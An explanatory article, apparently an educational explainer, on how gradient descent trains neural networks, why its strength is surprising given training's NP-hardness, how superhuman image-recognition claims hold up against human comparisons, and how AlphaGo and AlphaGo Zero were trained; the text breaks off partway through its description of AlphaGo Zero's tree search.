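# Why a crude search method, gradient descent, produced superhuman Go and image recognition, and what that suggests about stronger optimisers

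## What is gradient descent, and why is it called a crude search?

Gradient descent is a procedure for reducing a quantity that depends on many adjustable settings. It works out which slight change to the settings would lower the quantity fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the idea in 1847, and researchers now use versions of it to train almost every neural network. These include the network inside AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, and image classifiers that match or outperform people on some recognition tests.

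In theory, gradient descent looks too weak to have produced superhuman Go and image recognition. It uses only the slope at the current settings and isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that classical optimisation theory would predict that such a simple method gets stuck early. Some people reason that if a search this crude got so far, a stronger one might get much further, and might produce something of a different kind. How convincing this argument is depends on what gradient descent does and what "stronger" means.

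### A function with adjustable numbers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. In image recognition, its input is a list of pixel values and its output is a list of scores, one for each possible label. Layers of simple units turn the input into the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The most popular such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and engineers fix everything else in advance.

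Changing a network's parameters changes the function it computes, even if its wiring stays the same, so training amounts to a search for parameter settings that make the network perform its task well. Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* uses tic-tac-toe to illustrate exhaustive search, which means writing down every possible strategy, playing them all against one another, and keeping the winner. This is infeasible for neural networks. If each parameter could take just ten values, a network with 100 parameters would have $10^{100}$ possible settings, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the largest networks in use when Cotra wrote, in 2021, had hundreds of billions of parameters. The practical alternative is local search, which starts from some setting, usually a random one, makes a small change that improves performance, and repeats.

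Improvement means a lower loss, which is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. A common loss is the sum of the squared differences between each output and its target.

### One step with numbers

The smallest possible network has one parameter, $w$, and multiplies its input by it, so the prediction is $wx$. Give it one training example, with input $x = 2$ and target 6. (The right answer is $w = 3$.) Starting from $w = 1$, the prediction is 2, which misses the target by 4, and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is

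$$\frac{d}{dw}(wx-6)^2 = 2x(wx-6) = 2 \cdot 2 \cdot (-4) = -16.$$

A slope of −16 means that raising $w$ by a tiny amount lowers the loss by about sixteen times that amount. Gradient descent moves $w$ downhill by the size of the slope multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, the move is 1.6, so $w$ becomes 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. The slope there is only −3.2, so the next move is shorter, taking $w$ to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026.

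Someone has to choose the step size, and a bad choice makes the procedure fail. With a step size of 0.3, the first step overshoots to $w = 5.8$, where the loss is about 31, and every later step increases the loss further.

The loss has one slope for each parameter, and the gradient is the list of all these slopes. Estimating it by nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would take a billion reruns per step for a network with a billion parameters. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as two passes. The forward pass computes the output of every unit, from the bottom layer to the top. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time to find how a small change in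 each unit's total input affects the loss. Multiplying that effect by the value that arrived along a connection gives the slope for that connection's weight. Backpropagation saves computation because each layer reuses the results from the layer above it.

One of their demonstrations trained a network with six binary inputs and two hidden units (units between the input and the output) to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, gradient descent had found a neat solution that nobody had built into the network. For each hidden unit, the weights in mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so every symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero.

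Rumelhart and colleagues added up the slopes over all 64 patterns before each step. With millions of training images that would be wasteful, so modern practice draws a small random batch of examples and steps along the gradient for that batch alone. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In the notation of Lavie and colleagues,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}(\theta_t),$$

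where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $\mathcal{B}$ for the batch. The estimate is noisy. Suppose the toy network has a second training example, with $x = 1$ and target 2. At $w = 2.6$ the original example gives a slope of −3.2, which calls for a larger $w$, and the new one gives +1.2, which calls for a smaller one. The average is −1.0. A batch of one can therefore send $w$ the wrong way on any given step, though over many steps the errors largely cancel.

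### The wrong valley

The loss $(2w-6)^2$ has a single valley, and with small enough steps the downhill path must end at the bottom of it. Networks with hidden layers rarely have so tidy a loss. A curve with two valleys is enough to show the trouble:

$$f(w) = w^4 - 4w^2 + w, \qquad f'(w) = 4w^3 - 8w + 1.$$

At $w = 1$ the slope is −3, so gradient descent moves right. With a step size of 0.05 it passes through 1.15, 1.26 and 1.31 and settles near 1.35, where the slope is zero and the curve has a value of about −2.6. This is a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it. The global minimum, the lowest point on the whole curve, is near −1.47, on the far side of a hump at $w \approx 0.13$, and has a value of about −5.4. The slope at 1.35 doesn't show that this deeper valley exists. A search that started at $w = 0$ would have moved left and found it.

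Gradient descent is called "crude" because it uses only local information, the slope at one point. It keeps no list of the alternatives it passed over and does not return to try them. When it stops, a slope of zero does not show that the answer is the best one, because the slope is zero at the bottom of shallow and deep valleys alike. "Suboptimal" is a milder criticism, meaning that the result may be worse than the best attainable, usually by an amount that nobody can measure because nobody knows where the global minimum is.

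Gradient descent is still more efficient than a cruder local search that generates random changes, tests them, and keeps the best. With billions of parameters, that search would need far too much computation. Cotra compares having the gradient to trying every direction at once.

### Better steps, same neighbourhood

Cleverer ways to choose the step have long existed. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the one-parameter network the curvature is 8, so the first step is 16/8 = 2 and $w$ lands exactly on 3. On the two-valley curve, starting again from $w = 1$, Newton's method goes to 1.75, then 1.46, then 1.36, and ends at 1.35, in the same wrong valley as before, despite taking much better steps. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that methods using second derivatives converge faster, but chose gradient descent for its simplicity. Another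 objection to using second derivatives is that the full table of curvatures for a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries.

They did adopt momentum, which adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous step to the current one:

$$\Delta w(t) = -\varepsilon \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}(t) + \alpha\, \Delta w(t-1),$$

with $E$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the step size. The parameters then behave something like a ball that picks up speed as it rolls, and they can coast over small bumps. Momentum would not rescue the search above, at least with small steps. The ball starts at a height of −2, the top of the hump is at 0.06, and a ball released from rest cannot roll higher than where it began.

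Two later methods are in wide use. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent slopes and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In effect, every parameter gets its own step size. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and evens out the momentum step for that matrix so that a few directions do not dominate the change. Both methods still search locally, following a single path in short moves from one setting to the next. Lavie and colleagues class almost all modern training methods as variants of SGD.

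In practice, large networks seldom get stuck in bad valleys, as Rumelhart and colleagues had already noticed in 1986. But this observation is not a guarantee, which raises the question of whether some other method could offer one.

### Could any method guarantee the best network?

The answer from complexity theory is fairly discouraging. An algorithm counts as fast, or "polynomial time", if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in November 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards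 Optiland* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity.

Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, in the late 1980s, that perfect training is hard even for a tiny network. The network has $n$ binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and each unit gives one of two outputs depending on whether a weighted sum clears a threshold. Deciding whether any weights reproduce all the labels in a given list of examples is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

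The proof turns another hard problem, set splitting, into a training set. The task in set splitting is to divide a collection of items in two so that no group on a given list falls wholly on one side. Blum and Rivest turn each item into a negative example and each group into a positive one, whose inputs are "on" for exactly the members of the group. They add one more positive example with every input off. Each of the two hidden units defines a flat boundary in the space of inputs, and together the boundaries must cut off all the negative examples and none of the positive ones. The items behind one boundary form one side of the split, and those behind the other form the second side. If a whole group were behind one boundary, simple addition shows that the group's positive example would be there too, so the weights would not fit the data. Weights that fit the data therefore exist exactly when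 a valid split exists. (Six extra examples rule out the other ways in which the output unit might combine the two boundaries.) A fast method for training this network would thus also solve set splitting quickly.

This is a worst-case result. Any given algorithm will fail on some training sets as the problem grows, but typical ones may be easy, and a different network may make even the hard ones easy. Blum and Rivest give an example of a different network helping. Training is also NP-complete for a variant of their network whose output depends on whether the two hidden units disagree. But a single threshold unit can fit any data that the variant can if it is also given the products of pairs of the original inputs, and standard methods train a single threshold unit in polynomial time.

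Gradient descent cannot train threshold units directly, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. ReLUs have useful slopes, but finding their best weights is still hard. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) proved that minimising the training error of a single ReLU is NP-hard for a broad range of loss functions, including squared error. Without the kink in the ReLU, the problem would be ordinary linear regression, which is easy. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) showed that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is NP-hard even when every example is a point in a plane and the question is only whether a perfect fit exists. Therefore, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within a fixed factor of the lowest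 possible, however large that factor is.

Exact algorithms do exist. The best one that Froese and Hertrich cite, by Raman Arora and colleagues, in effect tries every way the hidden units' boundaries could divide the data. Its running time grows as $2^k n^{dk}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each and $k$ hidden units. With 1,000 points in a plane and four hidden units, that is about $10^{25}$ operations.

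Some theorists argued that brute force of this kind is close to the best possible. Those arguments need another look because they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, for some constant $c$ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. OpenAI refuted ETH with a faster algorithm and a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a second refutation, and a month later Cook reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

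The refutation of ETH leaves two of the three claims in the main theorem of Froese and colleagues standing. The proof that the problem is NP-hard never depended on ETH, and neither did the proof that it is "W[1]-hard" in the number of inputs $d$. W[1]-hardness means, roughly, that the running time probably cannot be a fixed power of $n$ multiplied by a factor that depends on $d$ alone, although the refutation removes one reason for reading it that way. The third and sharpest claim, that no algorithm can bring the exponent of $n$ substantially below $d$, did assume ETH and has lost its support. That claim was the basis for calling brute force essentially the best one can do. A matching bound for perfect fits in Froese and Hertrich has lost its support as well. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) relied on the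 2021 bound from Froese and colleagues to call their own exact training algorithm "essentially optimal" for single neurons, so that description is no longer supported either.

Fortnow points out in the same Computational Complexity post that a bound without support may still be true. He adds that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman. It is also no use for training networks today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store.

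The surviving results concern only error on the training examples, not performance on new ones. They also exclude networks with at least as many hidden units as examples, since Froese and Hertrich note that such a network can always fit the data exactly. Brand and colleagues identify several restricted kinds of network for which optimal training takes only polynomial time. Still, unless P equals NP, no training method quickly finds the best network in every case, so better engineering could not give gradient descent a guarantee of doing so.

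### Four things "a stronger optimiser" can mean

An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score high on some measure. A Go program can contain more than one, so giving it a stronger optimiser could mean strengthening any of them.

A stronger optimiser may mean a training method that reaches a lower loss on the same network and examples. Newton's method did this on the one-parameter network, reaching the exact answer in one step. A lower training loss does not necessarily bring better play, because most positions in real games are not in the training data.

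They may instead mean a search that covers more of the parameter space, such as running plain gradient descent from many random settings and keeping the best result. On the two-valley curve, about half of the starting points between −2 and 2 lead down to the deeper valley, so a handful of restarts would almost certainly find it. Newton's method from a single start takes better steps but covers no more of the space, and it misses the deeper valley.

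Another option is to leave the parameters alone and have the program look further ahead before it moves. AlphaGo Zero does this with Monte Carlo tree search, an optimiser written by programmers that searches over moves. More computing time per move lets it explore more possible continuations of the game.

The remaining possibility is that the trained network itself searches, generating options internally and comparing them on some measure, although nobody wrote a search procedure into it. Gradient descent could produce such a network if searching lowered the loss. The strength of the network's search would be separate from the strength of the training method, so a crude method might produce a network that searches well, and a far better method might produce one that does not search at all.

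## In what sense did image recognition become superhuman?

The claim that networks recognise images better than people rests mainly on two contests, each with a fixed list of categories. One used 43 kinds of German road sign, and the other, the ImageNet challenge, used 1,000 kinds of object, animal and scene. Networks trained by gradient descent beat the published human score on road signs in 2011 and on ImageNet in 2015. The significance of those results depends on which people were tested and what they had to do.

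### Road signs

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues ran the road sign contest at a neural network conference in 2011 and describe it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They cut 51,840 images of signs, some only 15 pixels across, from about ten hours of video shot from a moving car, and set a quarter aside as the test. The winning entry, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, got 99.46% of the test images right.

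The organisers measured human accuracy in two ways. They split the 12,630 test images among 32 volunteers, about 400 each, who averaged 98.84%. They also tested eight people on 500 other images and asked the best of them to label the whole test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%, making roughly 100 mistakes against the winning entry's 68. The gap is statistically significant but small, and the same person beat every other program in the contest.

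*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that its winning entry, which averaged the outputs of 25 networks, outperformed humans by a factor of two. The average volunteer did make about twice as many errors as the entry, but the best volunteer made only about 1.4 times as many.

People and networks found different signs difficult. Speed limits accounted for more than 70% of the best person's mistakes, especially in small images where the digits run together. That person made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels. The networks did worst on a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which caused more than 15% of their errors and was bleached by overexposure in about half of its images. People have little trouble with that sign because no other has its shape. So the networks' advantage was largely in reading tiny, blurred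 digits, which a driver seldom has to do because the sign gets bigger as the car approaches. A later network reached 99.71% accuracy on the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs from the web, which paid workers sorted into about 22,000 categories through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its annual contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images and a separate test set. Each image has one official label, even if it shows several things, so the organisers ranked entries by top-five error. A program names five categories for each image, and its answer is wrong only if the official label is not among them. If a photograph labelled "horse cart" also shows a minibus, a program can list the minibus first and still be right if it lists "horse cart"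 too. Top-one error allows only one guess.

| Date | System | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, not a deep network | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training images) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2014 | One trained person | 5.1% |
| February 2015 | PReLU networks | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, introduced AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. Stochastic gradient descent adjusted the parameters after each batch of 128 images, making about 90 passes through the training set, or some 840,000 steps. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which the runner-up had an error of 26.2%.

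*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first error rate below the human figure, 4.94%, by combining six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71%, so it did not beat the human figure. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, which the same team published ten months later.

The training method hardly changed over these years. AlexNet and ResNet both used SGD with a momentum of 0.9, and both teams divided the step size by ten when progress stalled. ResNet got further because its designers changed the network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that an ordinary network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18. This would not happen with a good enough search, because the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its 18 layers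 and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. Gradient descent did not find those settings or any others as good.

The remedy was a shortcut around every few layers. If those layers compute $F(x)$ from an input $x$, the block now outputs

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

so a block can pass its input along simply by having its weights shrink towards zero. The shortcuts added no parameters in this comparison. They cut the 34-layer network's top-one error from 28.5% to 25.0% and left the 18-layer network at 27.9%. The search was as crude as before, but people had given it an easier problem.

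### What training found and what people supplied

Before 2012, most leading systems used features that engineers had designed by hand. A typical feature set, the histogram of oriented gradients, divides an image into small cells and tallies the directions in which brightness changes in each. Stallkamp and colleagues gave these features to their contestants and found that even a simple linear classifier using them identified 95.68% of road signs correctly.

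AlexNet started instead from raw pixels and random weights. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. After training, many of the filters responded to edges at a particular angle and spacing, and others to blobs of colour. Engineers didn't design these edge detectors. Backpropagation adjusts a filter only according to its effect on the final loss, and the detectors emerged because later layers could use their output to tell categories apart. Kaiming He and colleagues likewise describe the first filters of such networks as mostly edge and texture detectors. Detectors in later layers are more specific. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus worked out which image patches most excited the units of a similar network, and found some units that responded to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared photographs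 by the values they produced in AlexNet's last hidden layer. The closest matches to an elephant were elephants in other poses, even though the pixels were quite different.

People still supplied a great deal, including over a million labels and the use of convolution, in which a layer slides a small filter over the whole image and applies the same weights everywhere. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another. AlexNet's first layer needs about 35,000 weights with convolution, but would need nearly 40 billion if every pixel value had a separate connection to each of the layer's quarter of a million units.

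Even so, 1.2 million images were too few for 60 million parameters, so the team used data augmentation, which enlarges the training set by altering images without making their labels wrong. They cut random 224-pixel squares out of 256-pixel images and flipped some left to right, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that without this, the network fitted the training images much better than new ones.

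Engineers also chose where the search began. If each unit in layer $l$ receives $n_l$ inputs through random weights $w_l$, and ReLUs separate the layers, then the variance of the signal after $L$ layers is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_L] = \mathrm{Var}[y_1] \prod_{l=2}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_l\, \mathrm{Var}[w_l].$$

An older rule set the variance of the weights to $1/n_l$, which halves the signal at every layer. Over 30 layers the signal shrinks about a billionfold, and the gradients shrink too. Kaiming He and colleagues set the variance to $2/n_l$, which keeps the signal the same size from layer to layer. Their 30-layer network then trained, whereas it had not improved at all under the older rule.

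Faster chips mattered at least as much. Researchers had long considered deep networks hard to train by ordinary gradient descent. Cireşan and colleagues replied that computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics cards added a further speedup of 50 to 100 times. Their 25 road sign networks took 37 hours to train on four graphics cards. Much of the breakthrough therefore came from running a known search method for far more steps on far more data.

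### One person's score

The human error rate of 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) and describes a single person. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author, later wrote that he was that person. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing five categories for each from a list of 1,000 with 13 sample photographs beside every name. He labelled about one image a minute, though a dog or a monkey could take several minutes. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. By that standard, GoogLeNet was already "superhuman" in 2014.

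The first annotator got about 76 of his 1,500 images wrong, an error of about 5%. He beat the best network of the day, GoogLeNet, whose error on the same images was 6.8%. In 28 of his errors he could not tell similar kinds of animal apart (the list included more than 120 breeds of dog), and in another 18 he had overlooked the right category or forgotten that it existed. These two causes explain about 60% of his errors, and neither has much to do with eyesight. A dog breeder would have confused fewer animals, and more practice would have helped him miss fewer categories.

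GoogLeNet mistook one category for a similar one only seven times. It missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as a quill in someone's hand, while the annotator missed none for that reason. Another 13 of its errors were on images with photographic filters that changed their colours or contrast.

The annotator labelled only 1,500 images, so his true error rate could be anywhere between about 4.0% and 6.2%. The 4.94% result is therefore a statistical tie with him. ResNet's 3.57% is clearly better than his score, but it came from a team of networks compared against one person. Both annotators were wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 images they had both labelled, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. The 2.4% figure favours the pair because it assumes they would always know which of them was right, but it still suggests that several people working together would have been much harder to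 beat.

He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

### New photographs and corrected labels

A network that does well on a test set researchers have reused for years may do worse on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same site and a similar period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions. Every network did worse on the new set. Top-one accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for the deep networks. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, and its top-five accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years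 of progress.

The obvious explanation is that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images. The results do not fit it. If tuning were to blame, the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores by keeping only the easiest ones. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested whether the new photographs were also harder for people, in a year-long experiment with five trained participants. They first gave 40,000 images from the two test sets every label that applied, so that an answer could be right without matching the one official label.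 The five people were as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones, while every network got worse. Across all 1,000 categories, only the newest networks matched the best person. On the 590 categories of objects rather than living things, people were ahead of the best network by 4 points on the old photographs and 10 on the new.

Many of ImageNet's labels are doubtful, so small differences between top scores mean little. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 images in its validation set and gave more than one label to 14.9% of them. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues went over the same images with seven trained annotators, who could consult the guesses of several models. They judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong, found more than one category in 33.3% of the images, and found none of the 1,000 categories in 3.8%. Russakovsky's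 team had counted only five wrong labels in 1,500, but they were not relabelling from scratch.

The corrections hardly affected the best specialised classifier, EVA-02, whose top-one accuracy stayed at about 91%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also takes images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The difference is probably because specialised classifiers train on ImageNet's own labels and pick up the labellers' habits, including their errors. GPT-5.4 is still well behind them at this task, though it can do far more with an image.

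Volkov and colleagues report that general-purpose models label images better than the crowd workers who made ImageNet. The models and trained annotators are more closely matched. On a set of difficult images where the annotators disagreed with GPT-4o, an older model, they eventually accepted its answer about half the time.

### Unusual views and damaged images

ImageNet photographs mostly show things as people like to photograph them. For ObjectNet, a test set published in 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on standard tests. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet images they checked have wrong labels, which is far too few to explain the drop.

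In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three well-known networks, including ResNet, on images damaged in twelve ways. People were more accurate on almost every kind of damage. Networks trained on one kind overtook people on that kind but still did very badly on others. A year later, the same group showed networks a picture of a cat with its fur replaced by elephant skin. The networks tended to answer "elephant", while people tended to answer "cat", so the networks' high scores on ordinary photographs had come partly from recognising texture.

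Networks trained on much larger collections of web images have since closed most of this gap. *LAION-C* (2025) tests six distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to these networks. The best model was far more accurate than the best human observer when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the picture, and when a checkerboard pattern altered its brightness. The two were about level on mosaics, digital glitches and vertical lines, although most models were still worse than people on mosaics and glitches. These distortions are not aimed at any particular network, unlike images altered on purpose to cause errors.

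People and networks can be equally accurate and still see differently. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared which distorted images each got wrong. One person's mistakes predicted another person's answers better than they predicted any model's. Human accuracy also varied less than the models' across types of distortion.

### People against current models

Most recent comparisons use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, so they can test much more than naming the object in a photograph. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine scattered local cues into a whole. On one set of 60 items, two people averaged 66.7%, while three current models scored 30.0% (Qwen3.7-Plus), 28.3% (GLM-5V-Turbo) and 18.3% (GPT-5.5). Two people are a small sample, but the average over all participants and all 120 items was almost the same. The gap varied between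 families of items. The best model beat people 88% to 71% in one family, while people won 89% to 18% in another. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that people find easy, from reading text to tracking objects, also revealed consistent weaknesses in models.

Results are mixed for judging what a surface is made of. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), people were significantly better than every model at matching the appearance of materials to a reference. Without a reference, most of the larger models did as well as people or better. Those models had at most 38 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems. Models also have trouble identifying how an image has been damaged. In *DistortBench* (2026), when noise removal had made a picture too smooth, people identified the fault 83% of the time and models 26% on average.

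Models often have more difficulty reasoning about what they see than recognising it. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) paired 200 questions about videos with simpler questions about the visual details needed to answer them. Six of seven models got 70% to 86% of the simpler questions right, but scored 32 to 50 percentage points lower on the questions about how things move or what someone is trying to do.

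Machines are now better than non-specialists at assigning a photograph to one category from a long fixed list, if the machines have trained on many labelled examples of each category. Their lead is clearest for fine distinctions such as dog breeds. They also read small, blurred road signs more accurately than people do, and the best of them are better at recognising objects partly covered by stickers or shapes. In the 2020 comparison, trained people did better on ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, but that comparison predates today's best classifiers. People are still better than the models tested so far at assembling a whole from scattered cues, matching materials, spotting some kinds of image damage, and working out from a video how things will move or what someone intends.

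## How did AlphaGo Zero learn Go, and how much of its strength came from gradient descent?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without any human games and became far stronger than any person. Gradient descent adjusted its network much as it adjusts an image classifier, but the training examples came from a tree search that the program ran while playing against itself, rather than from the human-supplied labels that image classifiers use. The finished network plays at about professional level on its own and beats the best humans only when combined with the search.

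### Why Go resisted earlier programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. From the 1950s, programs for chess and similar games combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores the position at the end of each sequence (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). The standard search, minimax, assumes that each side will choose the best move for itself. Deep Blue used this design to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

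No program can search every possible game of chess or Go to the end. A game with $b$ legal moves per turn and $d$ turns has about $b^d$ possible sequences of moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) put $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, which gives more than $10^{123}$ sequences. For Go, $b$ is about 250 and $d$ about 150, which gives more than $10^{359}$. A program therefore has to search less deeply, by scoring positions before the game is over, or less broadly, by ignoring most moves.

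Chess programmers could limit the search depth because a simple evaluation, such as counting the pieces, gives a fairly good indication of who is winning. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive and what territory it will help to surround, which may not be settled for another hundred moves. Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go.

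Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, offered a way round the problem. Early versions judged a position by playing the game out from there many times with quick, partly random moves and averaging the results. The search then sampled the moves that did well more often, so its tree grew towards the promising lines. This took Go programs to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years. Plaat writes that experts in computer games expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

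### AlphaGo in 2016

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, added deep networks to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A policy network gave every legal move a probability, so the search could focus on fewer moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search didn't have to look as far ahead.

The policy network began by imitating people. Its training set came from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server, about 29 million positions in all. For each position $s$ in which a person had played move $a$, the program changed the parameters $\sigma$ in the direction

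$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma},$$

which makes the human move more probable. This is stochastic gradient ascent. Climbing the logarithm of a probability is the same as descending its negative, which is the usual loss for image classifiers, and the task itself was close to image recognition. The input was a 19 by 19 picture of the board, and the label was the move that a person had chosen. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

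A copy of this network then played games against earlier versions of itself. The update was the same as before, multiplied by +1 if the player had won and −1 if it had lost, so all the winner's moves became more probable and all the loser's became less probable. After a day of this training, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network learned to predict the results of self-play games. An early version, trained on complete human games, memorised their results because neighbouring positions in a game look almost the same and share a single result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

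AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger by itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a wider range of promising moves, whereas training on wins concentrates on a single best move.

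### One turn of AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the quick random playouts and the separate networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network whose parameters $\theta$ start at random. Its input is the current board position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. Its outputs are a list $p$ of probabilities for playing at each of the 361 points or passing, and a value $v$ between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win). Programmers supplied the rules of Go, the grid-shaped input, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important.

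Suppose that a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and gives the position a value of 0.1. Before moving, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

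$Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and $P$ is the network's probability for the move. $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much to explore. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it once, and updates the averages for the moves along the path.

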